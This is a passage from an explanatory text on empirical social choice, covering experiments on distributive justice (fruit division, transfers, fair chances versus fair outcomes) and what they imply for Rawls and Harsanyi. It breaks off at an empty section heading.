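Researchers call this method empirical social choice. Social choice theorists break a theory of justice down into axioms, short formal conditions that a fair rule should meet. Few people have opinions about axioms, and explaining the theory first could influence their answers. So the researcher writes a short story in which different rules lead to different divisions, and asks which division is just. Other respondents, chosen at random, read the same story with one feature changed. In *Empirical Social Choice*, Gaertner and Schokkaert (2011) use such results to examine the main theories of justice, including those of Rawls and Harsanyi.

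Usually nobody receives any money, which practitioners see as an advantage. Schokkaert and Tarroux argue that real behaviour reflects self-interest and a wish to make a good impression as well as people's norms, so a study of norms should keep self-interest out. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that their respondents would divide real fruit the same way, but they thought the answers would be a better guide than behaviour to what people consider just if the two differed.

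Critics object that people's answers may not mean much when nothing is at stake. For judgments about other people's pay, this worry seems exaggerated, since Hufe and Weishaar found almost identical choices with and without a real person's earnings at stake. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a Finnish survey by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo that measured inequality aversion in two ways. One question proposed a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to help people with less than €800, but only €25 of every €100 would reach them. The other offered a choice between two sets of wages, one more equal and the other higher on average. On a scale like the one for relative risk aversion, the median implied by the answers was below 0.5 for the tax question and above 3 for the wage question.

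The same population looked nearly indifferent to inequality in one question and strongly averse to it in the other, perhaps because respondents distrusted the government or preferred whatever the question presented as the starting point. Comerford and colleagues (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, also found that people were less willing to sacrifice total health for equality in a COVID-19 scenario than in an abstract one. In *Manipulating Allocation Justice*, a simple change of framing increased support for a Talmudic rule that divides equally only the disputed part of the goods.

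The percentages from a single questionnaire therefore deserve little trust. Comparisons between two versions of the same story are more reliable because the versions share most of their wording.

### Grapefruit and avocados

In Yaari and Bar-Hillel's story, 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados are to be divided between Jones and Smith. Both men value the fruit only for its "vitamin F", and want as much of it as possible. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. They cannot trade afterwards.

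Jones loses no vitamins if Smith gets all the avocados, so the difficult part is dividing the grapefruit. Moving one grapefruit from Jones to Smith takes 100 milligrams from Jones and gives Smith 50, the same rate of loss as in Hörisch's experiment. The table shows the five divisions respondents could choose from, the vitamins each man would get, and the percentage of respondents who chose each division in three versions of the story.

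| Jones's share of the fruit | Jones | Smith | Total | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 900 | 750 | 1,650 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

In the needs version, maximin gives each person 800 milligrams, while a utilitarian who counts milligrams as welfare would give Jones all the grapefruit. Hardly anyone chose the utilitarian division.

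Yaari and Bar-Hillel then made Smith's metabolism worse. When he could extract only 20 milligrams from each fruit, maximin gave him eight grapefruit and all the avocados, which left both men with 400 milligrams. Again 82 percent chose the maximin division. When he could extract only 9.1 milligrams, maximin left Jones with two grapefruit and both men with about 200 milligrams, and support fell to 38 percent. Another 27 percent gave Jones six grapefruit and Smith everything else, which left Smith with about 36 milligrams less than under maximin and Jones with 400 more.

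A majority therefore still chose maximin when Jones lost five milligrams for each one Smith gained, but not when Jones lost eleven. These respondents were still far more favourable to maximin than Hörisch's students, few of whom chose it even when the better-off lost only two units for each one the worse-off gained. The respondents had nothing at stake themselves, and they were dividing something the recipients needed. As in the spectator experiments with pairs of workers, some may have wanted equality for its own sake. The story also set no minimum requirement for the vitamin, so respondents had no reason to choose a floor constraint.

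In the tastes version, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The two men are in the same tax bracket. The most popular choice was now to give Jones all the grapefruit. When Smith would pay only 20 cents, 47 percent chose this division, and only 6 percent gave Smith enough extra fruit to make the two shares equally valuable to their owners. Most respondents did compensate Smith when the difference was his poor metabolism.

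In the beliefs version, the men disagree about what the fruit contains, and nobody knows who is right. A third of respondents gave each man half of everything, which guarantees them equal vitamins whoever is right. But the men would both prefer a different division, because Jones thinks his avocados are worthless. About half of respondents chose the division in which each man believes he is getting 800 milligrams, though the two beliefs cannot both be true. More than half of 44 economists and economics graduate students made the same choice after having several weeks to think about it.

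Yaari and Bar-Hillel tried to isolate the role of beliefs with a story about an inheritance. An estate is worth $1,000, but one heir is convinced it is worth $1,200 and the other is convinced it is worth $800. The heirs do not speak to each other. Of 62 people, 52 percent gave each heir $500, and 48 percent gave the first $600 and the second $400, so that each would think he had received half.

In *Mr. Fairmind is Post-Welfarist*, Schokkaert treats the difference between needs and tastes as evidence against welfarism, the view that only people's levels of welfare matter in judging a distribution. Welfarists would divide the fruit the same way in both versions, whether they applied maximin or maximized total welfare. One could object that milligrams of a vitamin and cents per pound measure different things, so the welfare levels in the two versions were not equal.

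Another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems avoids this objection because both men's claims concern health. Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, but he can absorb it only with a second vitamin found only in avocados. Smith needs just the second vitamin. The possible combinations of benefits are the same as in the original needs problem, yet only 37 percent of 110 respondents chose equal benefits, and 38 percent chose the largest total. The respondents were therefore judging more than the final benefits. One possible reason for the result is that the largest total gives each man six avocados, the only fruit they both need, and an even split of a scarce good looks fair.

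The setting may also have affected the answers. Applicants had five minutes to answer the question at the end of the university's entrance exam, and some may have looked for a correct solution instead of consulting their sense of justice. But people who answered in the more relaxed setting of a lecture gave similar responses. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* reports more problems of this type, and its results made it hard to state a more specific general rule than "shares should reflect relevant differences between people".

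### One disabled person and up to four children

The fruit problems have only two recipients, so they cannot show how many other people must benefit before respondents stop favouring the worst-off. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, reports a case designed to test this. A small society can spend a sum of money either on helping a disabled person learn some basic skills, so that she depends less on others, or on educating an intelligent child. The child will be better off than the disabled person either way. In three further versions, the same money would educate two, three or four children.

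Under maximin, the disabled person always gets the help, because she remains the worst-off however many children there are. Between 1989 and 2003, Gaertner presented the case to economics and business students at the University of Osnabrück. His data on their answer patterns give these percentages in favour of helping her.

| Children who would otherwise benefit | 1989 (65 students) | 2003 (99 students) |
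|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 86% |
| Two | 85% | 61% |
| Three | 77% | 39% |
| Four | 72% | 33% |

In both 1989 and 2003, nearly everyone gave the disabled person priority over a single child. In 1989 most students still gave her priority however many children there were, but by 2003 she no longer had majority support once there were three. The share who supported her in all four versions fell with every survey, from 72 percent in 1989 to 58, 49, 40 and finally 32 percent. The share who first supported her and then switched to the children rose from a fifth to just over half.

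A second case produced a similar trend. A country emerging from dictatorship can get a large loan if it denies workers the right to strike and the free choice of occupation. The workers are the worst-off group, and with each successive version more of the other groups would gain from the loan. The share of students who refused the loan in every version fell from 74 to 36 percent.

These declines remain after adjusting for the students' age, sex, work experience, income expectations and parents' occupations. They are also hard to attribute to the format, because Gaertner used the same four questions every year, although asking four in a row may well encourage people to switch at some point. He suggests that the poor state of German schools and universities had made education seem more urgent, which is plausible for the first case but does not explain the second. Because the students all came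 from one faculty of one university, we cannot tell whether Germans in general had changed their minds.

The students who switched did not necessarily become utilitarians. They knew who would be better off than whom, but not by how much, so they could not add up the benefits. Several also commented that education makes a country more prosperous, so they may have expected the money to help others besides the children in the story.

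### A transfer that many people reject

Maximin and average maximization are both controversial, but most economists accept a weaker condition called the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. According to this principle, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one improves a distribution as long as the giver remains the richer of the two. Formally, if person i has income yᵢ, person j has a lower income yⱼ, and δ is an amount small enough that

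yᵢ − δ > yⱼ + δ,

then moving δ from i to j reduces inequality and raises social welfare.

Schokkaert and Tarroux report how Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell tested the principle on 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel. The students read about two economic programmes for an imaginary country, Alfaland, that would lead to different lists of incomes:

A = (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)
B = (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

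List B is list A after the person with 7 gives 1 to the person with 4, so anyone who accepts the principle should think B is better. Only 47 percent of students agreed with the principle in numerical questions like this. When Amiel and Cowell stated the principle in words, agreement fell to 33 percent, and few students wanted to revise their earlier answers.

Many students seem to have been thinking about the poorest person, who has 1 in both lists but is further behind the next person in B. Almost everyone approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest, but many rejected the assumption that a transfer can be judged by looking only at the two people involved.

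The two lists have the same average, lowest income and range, so they are equally good under all four of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's rules. Students could mark the programmes as equally good, and anyone strictly following one of those rules should have done so. Some of the students who did not endorse the principle may therefore have been indifferent to the transfer rather than opposed to it.

Only about 55 percent of the students agreed that a society becomes better off when one person's income rises and nobody else's falls. Most of the disagreement concerned raises for people already near the top. The students may have thought that such a raise would make poorer people feel worse off. If so, they could still accept that a change is good when it increases one person's welfare and reduces nobody's, because they would think that a raise for the rich reduces poorer people's welfare.

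### A floor that respondents did not choose

The most popular rule in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments has done less well in questionnaires. In *Competing allocation principles*, Schwettmann (2012) tested what he calls truncated utilitarianism, which maximizes total wealth after guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This is the same as a floor constraint when the number of people is fixed. But Schwettmann's students could not set the floor, because the stories gave them a poverty line.

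Support for the division this rule selected was rather low. This surprised Schwettmann, because the division was close to an equal split and he had included reasons of efficiency and responsibility in the stories to make it more acceptable. But many students wanted to respect the poverty line unconditionally. Arguments about responsibility influenced this view somewhat, but arguments about efficiency did not. Schwettmann concludes that people may want a higher floor than the poverty line, or may dislike inequality more than he had expected.

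Schwettmann's results suggest that guaranteeing a minimum is much more popular than maximizing the average above it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could make the average matter less by setting a high minimum, but Schwettmann's students could not.

Experiments with real money also show concern for a minimum. In *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026) ran five dictator-game experiments with 446 people in Germany and Georgia. A substantial share gave up some of their own income, and some of the total income, so that others could satisfy their basic needs. Dohmen and colleagues could distinguish this motive from maximin, which would require helping the poorest person even after her basic needs were met.

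Schokkaert's review of earlier research found that the public strongly favours a minimum that nobody should fall below. But people want to check that the needy are really in need, and they are reluctant to support those who could work but choose not to. Some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students made the same distinction.

### Observers and participants

Most of these stories put the respondent outside the society. In *To be or not to be involved* (2006, published in a journal in 2009), Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner tested whether people judge differently when they imagine living in the society. They divided Alfaland into five regions with different incomes. Some respondents judged the lists of incomes as outside observers, while others imagined having an equal chance of being assigned to each region, as behind Harsanyi's veil.

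Observers generally followed the transfer principle more often than people who imagined being involved, although the Israeli students did not fit this pattern. Traub and colleagues' 2005 experiment with money gave a similar result when participants knew the odds. Nobody in the questionnaire could lose anything, so imagining a risk seems to be enough to change people's judgments.

Kristof Bosmans and Schokkaert asked students to compare the pay at two firms that were each about to hire 100 graduates. Some students judged as impartial observers and others as though they would get one of the jobs. Only 10 to 13 percent gave answers consistent with the axioms of expected utility theory. This is another problem for Harsanyi, whose argument requires people behind the veil to follow those axioms.

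In both questionnaires and paid experiments, people also accept inequality more readily when it comes from effort than when it comes from luck, and support for the transfer principle is weak. In the 2009 experiment in Hannover, students' rankings of income distributions were consistent with the principle in 58 percent of the relevant comparisons behind the veil and 62 percent as spectators, compared with the 50 percent expected from random rankings.

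Different methods give different results on whether people consider it an improvement to raise one person's income while leaving everyone else's unchanged. Only about 55 percent of Amiel and Cowell's students did, but the Hannover students' rankings favoured such raises in 92 percent of comparisons behind the veil and 83 percent as spectators. In an earlier experiment by Steven Beckman and colleagues in the United States, Russia, Taiwan and China, people behind a veil voted against such raises only 10 percent of the time.

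Schokkaert and Tarroux suspect that people in a laboratory feel they are supposed to earn as much money as possible. Behind a veil, self-interest also favors raises, because any raise might be one's own. But self-interest cannot explain the choices of the spectators, who were also much keener on raises than the students who answered questionnaires. The spectators were dividing small payments among a handful of fellow students who would soon go home and spend the money elsewhere, whereas people in a country like Alfaland have to live alongside those who are getting richer.

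## Do people want fair chances or fair outcomes?

Questionnaires that list incomes show what each person ends up with, but not how they came to get it. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this distinction to criticize Harsanyi. In Diamond's example, two people have an equal claim to a good they can't share. Someone could give it to one of them outright or toss a coin for it. Either way, one person gets the good and the other gets nothing, but the coin toss seems fairer.

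### One treat and two children

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a later version by Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. In the table, 1 means a treat and 0 means none. The first two rows are Diamond's options. In the third, the mother tosses a coin to decide whether both children get a treat or neither does.

| Option | Heads: Abby, Ben | Tails: Abby, Ben | Abby's chance | Ben's chance |
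|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Toss for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |

Harsanyi's theory ranks a society's options by expected utility, just as a person would rank gambles. Let W(1, 0) be the social value of Abby having the treat and W(0, 1) the value of Ben having it. Tossing for it is then worth

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

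If the children are equally deserving, W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are equal, so the toss is worth as much as giving the treat to Abby. Harsanyi's veil leads to the same answer, because someone with an equal chance of being Abby or Ben has an even chance of the treat whether the mother tosses a coin or picks Abby.

A mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than simply give it to Abby or Ben violates the independence condition of expected utility theory. Under this condition, if she is indifferent between two outcomes, she must remain indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. She is indifferent between Abby getting the treat and Ben getting it. Mixing each outcome half and half with Abby getting it produces a certain treat for Abby in one case and the coin toss in the other, so she should be indifferent between those too. Diamond accepted this reasoning for a person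 choosing for herself but not for a society, which he thought could also care about how it reaches an outcome.

Diamond's mother cares about ex ante fairness, which is equality of people's chances before anyone knows how a risk will turn out. Ex post fairness is equality of what people have afterwards. The last two rows of the table both give each child an even chance of a treat, so they are equally fair ex ante, but only "both or neither" guarantees that the children end up equal. A utilitarian is again indifferent, because the expected number of treats is one in both rows.

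A mother can prefer "both or neither" without violating independence. Suppose she values an outcome at the total number of treats minus half the gap between the children. Tossing for the treat is worth ½ however the coin lands, while "both or neither" is worth 2 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 1. But if each child cares only about getting a treat, neither has any reason to share her preference. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that judging by outcomes can mean overriding what everyone prefers for themselves, while judging by chances can mean choosing an option that turns out worse however the lottery ends.

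Schokkaert and Tarroux also describe an experiment by Rohde and Rohde (2015), in which 55 people in Rotterdam ranked ways of paying ten others. In one version, each of the ten would get 10 or 5. The participants preferred drawing five winners at random to picking the five by student number, as Diamond would have expected. They also preferred a single lottery that gave all ten people the same amount to drawing five winners, which looks like a concern for equal outcomes. But they ranked ten separate lotteries at least as high as the single one, although separate lotteries usually leave people unequal. Schokkaert and Tarroux suspect that the way the experiment displayed the options drew attention to chances and away from unequal outcomes.

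### Which lotteries people accept

People who stand to lose from a lottery also care whether it is fair. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied games in which players could accept or reject proposals. A working-paper version reports that players treated an unbiased lottery as an acceptable substitute for an equal division. They accepted and rejected proposals in similar patterns whichever was available. Players were also more willing to accept an unequal result from an unbiased draw than from a biased one.

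The same holds when a lottery assigns positions instead of payoffs, as it does in most veil experiments. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide some money with another player, and if that player rejects the offer, both get nothing. In *Everyone Wants a Chance*, Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012) varied the players' chances of becoming the proposer, usually the better position. The more unequal those chances were, the less often players accepted a given offer, so proposers offered more.

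Many people would rather avoid lotteries. *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2020) reports two experiments in which most people did not choose a lottery if they could see the alternative as non-random. *Sharing or gambling?* (Kocher, Krawczyk and Le Lec, 2013) let people choose between sharing a prize and a lottery for all of it. Those in a weaker position than the other person were relatively keen to gamble, while those in a stronger position were cautious. A person who asks for a coin toss may therefore care more about having a chance to catch up than about using a fair procedure.

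### Giving away chances of winning

Experimenters can separate concern for fair chances from concern for fair outcomes by letting people give away some of their chances of winning. If only one person can win, every possible result is unequal, so someone who cares only about final payoffs, and even slightly prefers to win, should keep every chance. Someone who cares only about chances should give away the same number whether only one player can win or each player has a separate draw and both could win.

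*Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2012) reports a test of this question with 152 students at the University of Maryland, half of whom had 100 tokens to divide with another student. When each token was worth 10 cents, they gave away an average of 21. When each token was a 1 percent chance of winning a $10 prize that only one of the two could win, they gave away an average of 18, and 43 percent of them gave at least one. Concern for final payoffs alone can't explain this. Students also gave similar amounts when each student had a separate draw, which fits a concern for chances.

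Le Lec (2019), in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*, reprints a 2010 paper with Michał Krawczyk in which separate draws did seem to matter. Their experiment had 128 participants in Amsterdam, mostly students. Thirty-five of those who had ten tokens to divide gave away at least one when each token was worth a guaranteed sum of money. These 35 gave an average of 2.43 tokens when each was worth €2, 1.98 when each was a 10 percent chance of winning €20 in separate draws, and 1.34 when only one player could win the €20.

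The difference between the two kinds of lottery suggests that people also care about final payoffs, because separate draws allow both players to win. But the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05), and weaker in a regression covering all the choices (p = 0.12). The higher figure for certain payments is less informative, because Krawczyk and Le Lec selected these 35 people for having been generous with such payments.

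Brock and colleagues also concluded that both chances and outcomes matter, partly because students gave less when their gift gave the recipient a chance of a prize rather than a sure payment. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also titled *Dictating the Risk*, replied that this was weak evidence against the view that people care only about chances. Giving did not differ significantly between the most relevant versions of the experiment, and the versions also differed in how much they revealed about the giver's choice. Brock and colleagues had also assumed that students were indifferent to risk.

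The assumption about risk matters because 20 tokens gave the recipient either a certain $2 or a 20 percent chance of $10. If money's value to the recipient rises with its square root, that chance is worth only 40 cents to her. A student who cared only about people's prospects might therefore give less when the gift was a chance, because it did the recipient less good. Freundt and Lange (2017) note that theories of fair chances can include risk aversion in different ways, so a drop in giving doesn't rule out all such theories. These experiments show fairly clearly that some people value fair chances, but less clearly whether those people also care about outcomes.

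### When spectators see who took the risk

Spectators have no chances of their own at stake. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2016) in which 90 people in Maastricht divided about €16 between two others. One received her share for certain, while the other received a gamble worth her own share on average.

| What the second person received | Average share she was given |
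|---|---|
| Her share for certain | €8.39 |
| An even chance of 1.5 times or half her share | €8.50 |
| An 80% chance of 1.25 times her share, otherwise nothing | €8.13 |
| An even chance of twice her share or nothing | €7.33 |
| A 20% chance of five times her share, otherwise nothing | €5.10 |

Cettolin and Riedl then worked out which view of fairness best fitted each spectator's choices. For 43 percent it was equal expected payoffs, which means assigning €8 to each person even when one of them will probably get nothing. Another 36 percent chose like utilitarians who took people's dislike of risk into account, 14 percent tried to equalize final payoffs, and 7 percent equalized expected utilities. The split between the 36 and 14 percent is uncertain, because utilitarianism and equal final payoffs lead to the same shares for three of the four gambles. But together these two groups made up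 half the spectators, and both gave less to the person facing the gamble when the risk was high.

In a 2013 experiment by Alexander Cappelen, James Konow, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden, people first chose between a safe option and a risky one, and spectators then redistributed the money. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, the spectators were willing to take money from lucky risk-takers to compensate unlucky ones, but not from people who had chosen the safe option.

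Suppose two people choose a gamble between $20 and nothing, one wins and one loses, and a third person takes a safe $8. The two gamblers had the same chances and the same opportunity to refuse, so ex ante fairness gives a spectator no reason to move money between them. Spectators in the experiment did so anyway, which suggests that equal chances were not enough for them. But they let the cautious person keep her $8 rather than equalizing everyone's payoffs. Johanna Mollerstrom and colleagues (2015) found that spectators compensated people less for unavoidable bad luck if they had done nothing to control the risks they faced.

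### Before and after the draw

In Machina's story, Abby wins a coin toss for a treat and Ben asks for another toss. He argues that their mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abby the treat, so she should still prefer it now. Their mother tells him that he has had his chance. Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people would stick to the result of the toss, as she did, and found that most did not.

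In one experiment, students in San Diego divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already divided ten others, and one of the 20 tickets would win a family $10. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, a student could even out their chances by giving two to A and eight to B. In one version, 67 percent of the divisions equalized the families' overall chances.

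The experimenters then told some students that one of their own tickets had won, but not which one, and unexpectedly let them change their division. The computer's tickets no longer mattered, so splitting the student's ten tickets equally now gave each family an even chance. Students revised 68 percent of these divisions, usually to five tickets each. Across the four main versions, students changed 44 percent of the divisions they could revise from equal overall chances to five tickets each. In only 17 percent, students equalized overall chances at the start and, like Machina's mother, kept their original division.

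A student who plans to switch like this doesn't give the families equal chances at the start. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A, and the student gives all ten of hers to family B but plans to split her tickets equally between the families if one of them wins. Family A then has a 50 percent chance of winning with the computer's tickets and a 25 percent chance with the student's, or 75 percent altogether.

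Students were willing to give up prize money that would have gone to the families in order to keep the chances fair. Some could increase the prize by moving all their tickets to the family they had given fewer to. They turned down an extra 10 cents in 75 percent of cases and an extra $5 in 47 percent. Refusing meant that the winning family received less, even though the students had no reason to think one family more deserving than the other. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe this sacrifice for ex ante fairness.

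Andreoni and colleagues considered whether the students who switched had changed their minds in a way they would have wanted to prevent, or might have been following a rule of treating the families equally in whatever remained to be decided. When 72 students could give up the right to revise, they did so 41 percent of the time and insisted on keeping it 30 percent of the time. But those who had switched to five tickets for each family at both earlier opportunities kept the right more than half the time and gave it up only 17 percent of the time.

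The researchers also asked 46 students to say in advance what they wanted done if one of their own tickets won. Of these plans, 57 percent called for five tickets each, and only 16 percent kept the families' overall chances equal. Many students therefore planned to switch before they learned anything, which is good evidence that they were following a rule. Some said they had used the same logic both times, and none mentioned any tension between their choices.

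Since only one family could win, these students were equalizing chances both before and after the news. A variant with divisible money shows more directly how people move from equalizing chances to equalizing outcomes. Students divided $10 between the families, knowing that their division and the computer's were equally likely to count. If the computer had chosen $8 for A and $2 for B, a student could even out the families' prospects by choosing $2 for A and $8 for B. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that about half the choices evened out prospects this way, while about a fifth gave each family $5. Once students knew that their own division would count, about half the choices gave each family $5.

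### What a fair draw leaves to choose

In most veil experiments, people already have the equal chances that Diamond wanted. In Hörisch's experiment, for example, both students had the same prospects, whether the payoffs were 12 and 0 or 4 and 4. Someone who cared only about equal chances would have had no reason to prefer 4 and 4. Students who did prefer it must have been thinking about outcomes, insuring themselves, or both. The same is true of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups that asked for an income floor when a draw would assign their incomes.

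A fair draw may also make people more tolerant of inequality. A student might accept a split of 12 and 0 because everyone had the same chance of the 12, but object if the experimenter gave it to someone without a draw. Her choice behind the veil is then weak evidence of whether she would accept the same gap in a society where some people start with much better prospects than others.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 18 working groups had no such draw, and good spellers were likely to earn more. None of these groups chose to maximize the average, compared with ten of the other 63. If both sets of groups were equally likely to choose it, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance that all ten would be among the 63. The difference fits the idea that unequal chances make people want more equal outcomes, but the working groups also read about taxes, which may have influenced them.

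An experimenter could test this idea by telling some groups that a fair draw will assign their incomes, and others that a rule favouring certain seats has already assigned them. If nobody knows which seats the rule favours, everyone has the same reason to be cautious, so any extra demand for equality in the second set of groups would be a response to the unfair procedure.

People behind a veil also choose before the draw, when equal chances may seem fairer than they will afterwards. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's taxpayers were still satisfied with their rule after they saw their earnings, but that rule protected people who did badly. A group that had chosen to maximize the average would be a harder test of whether satisfaction lasts, because its unlucky members would have no such protection.

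## Can these experiments confirm or refute Rawls or Harsanyi?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that Rawls's and Harsanyi's conjectures had "proved wrong". That is true if the conjectures were that ordinary students would agree to maximize the lowest income or the average income. But Rawls's argument is about people who know much less than the students did and are choosing much more than an income. Harsanyi's argument is about average utility, which a guaranteed minimum can raise. The experiments therefore refute less of either theory than Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought. Whether they support a different principle depends on whether agreement among real people is a reason to think a rule is just.

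### From a vote to a principle of justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer set out their reasoning in steps:

1. If everyone would accept a principle under ideally impartial conditions, it is a valid principle of justice.
2. A laboratory veil approximates those conditions.
3. So if people in the laboratory agree on a principle unanimously, it has a claim to be valid.

They add that if a principle can't win substantial support in the laboratory, we can presume it should be rejected. They admit that both arguments have large gaps and that other approximations of the ideal might give different results.

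No experiment can test the claim that a principle is valid if people would choose it under ideal conditions, because that is a moral claim. It is also unclear which conditions are ideal. Rawls and Harsanyi describe different veils. Spectators with no stake are impartial too, yet they often choose more equality than people behind a veil. If two impartial procedures lead to different rules, the claim seems to make both rules valid.

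Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend the second step with a comparison to physics. Nobody can make a perfect vacuum, but physicists can still test a theory of how objects move in one, because its predictions should improve as the air gets thinner. A theory of choice behind the veil should likewise predict better as laboratory conditions get closer to the ideal. This standard is reasonable, but meeting it takes a series of experiments that get steadily closer to that ideal. Physicists can also calculate the effect of the remaining air, whereas we have no way to calculate how a student would vote if she forgot her own politics and ambitions.

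The third step is too permissive as it stands, because each of the four rules won the unanimous support of at least one group and so has a claim to be valid. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought it mattered that so many separate groups reached the same result. But the 18 groups that chose something else are evidence too, and it is hard to say how common a choice must be before it counts as just.

### When Rawls thinks maximin is reasonable

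Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, says that maximin is not a suitable rule for most choices under uncertainty. He gives three conditions that make it plausible, and thinks the case for it is strongest when all of them hold:

- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- She cares very little about gaining more than the minimum she can guarantee herself.
- The options she rejects could turn out in ways she could hardly accept.

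Rawls illustrates the maximin rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars. A person picks a row without knowing which column will apply.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin favors decision 3 because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the worst outcomes of the other two are losses of $700 and $800. If the three circumstances are equally likely, Harsanyi would also choose decision 3, because it has the highest average gain, about $633 compared with $433 for each of the others.

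Another of Rawls's examples does separate the two rules. One option pays either nothing or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, the first option might pay 1,000, while the second pays at most 1 but guarantees a thousandth. Maximin always selects the second option, and Rawls accepts that this becomes irrational once n is large enough. The difference principle seems to have the same problem, since it could make the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny.

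Rawls replies that the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions taken together, and not to dividing sums of money among particular people. Where everyone has equal liberties and a fair chance at every position, he expects higher rewards at the top to pay for training and effort that also help the people at the bottom. He thinks a choice between a billion dollars and a penny would then never come up.

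The tables in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklet are much closer to the cases Rawls sets aside. They list incomes without describing the institutions that produced them. In the sample problem, giving the poorest tenth the last $1,000 lowers average income by $1,800, and Rawls could say that a just economy would not present that choice. But whether he would be right depends on how real economies work. If real tax policies sometimes offer the poorest a small gain at a large cost to everyone else, the students' reluctance to accept that trade is relevant.

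The usual income experiment also leaves out liberty, which Rawls thought people would be least willing to gamble with. His examples of outcomes the parties could hardly accept are slavery, serfdom and other serious losses of liberty. His two principles protect equal liberties first, then fair opportunity, and only then apply the difference principle to income. Someone who would never risk her freedom for money might still risk a low payment for a chance at a higher one.

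The experiments provide some evidence about the condition that people care little for gains above the minimum. Most students wanted a minimum, but they also wanted incomes above it to be as high as possible, and several opposed the range constraint because it would limit their earnings. Rawls could answer that the students knew their own ambitions, which his parties do not. But he also assumes that the parties prefer more primary goods to fewer, so he has to explain why they would care so little about income above the minimum.

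### Rawls's case against a guaranteed minimum

Rawls considered a rule much like the one most groups chose. It keeps his equal liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility above a social minimum. He rejected this mixed view but found it much harder to argue against than ordinary utilitarianism. He also wrote that even if a mixed view won, his theory would achieve one of its chief aims, which was to provide an alternative to utilitarianism. A convincing victory for the floor constraint would therefore leave much of his theory intact.

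Rawls's three conditions for maximin do little to support the difference principle over a rule that guarantees a minimum. If that minimum is high enough, it already rules out the worst economic outcomes, so someone who chooses this rule instead isn't risking anything intolerable.

Rawls's main objection was that the mixed view does not settle how high the minimum should be. Someone who raises it when the country can afford more and lowers it when the cost becomes too great may be following the difference principle without realizing it, and she can't explain what other standard she is using. This description fits the Warsaw groups better than the North American ones. In the sample problem, most of the minimums set by the North American groups would lead to the distribution with the highest average, so most of those groups do not appear to be following the difference principle.

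Rawls later gave up this argument. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron had pointed out that the minimum could be set at what people need for a decent life, which is how many of the students thought about it. Rawls then argued that such a minimum might prevent revolt but still leave the poorest feeling that society was not really theirs. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's low earners were fairly satisfied with the floor constraint after three rounds of work, but that is weak evidence of how people would feel after living under it all their lives. A better test would assign some groups to a floor constraint and others to the difference principle, then compare how committed the low earners in each felt to their group.

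Rawls also defended the difference principle as a form of reciprocity. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, and different tax rates would produce these incomes:

| Policy | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Highest minimum | $16,000 | $30,000 | $23,000 |
| Highest average | $14,000 | $40,000 | $27,000 |

Rawls imagines starting from equal division and gradually lowering taxes for as long as both the more advantaged and the less advantaged gain. This stops at the policy with the highest minimum, because after that the more advantaged can gain only if the less advantaged lose.

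Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that nothing justifies moving in small steps from equal division. The policy with the highest average also makes everyone better off than equal division does, and moving from that policy to the one with the highest minimum makes the more advantaged worse off. Mutual benefit therefore doesn't favour the difference principle over a floor constraint that both policies satisfy. Otsuka still thinks the difference principle is right, but for a different reason, which depends on whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. A vote behind a veil cannot refute this defence or Rawls's own argument from reciprocity, because neither is a prediction about how people choose when they don't know their position.

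### Average income and average utility

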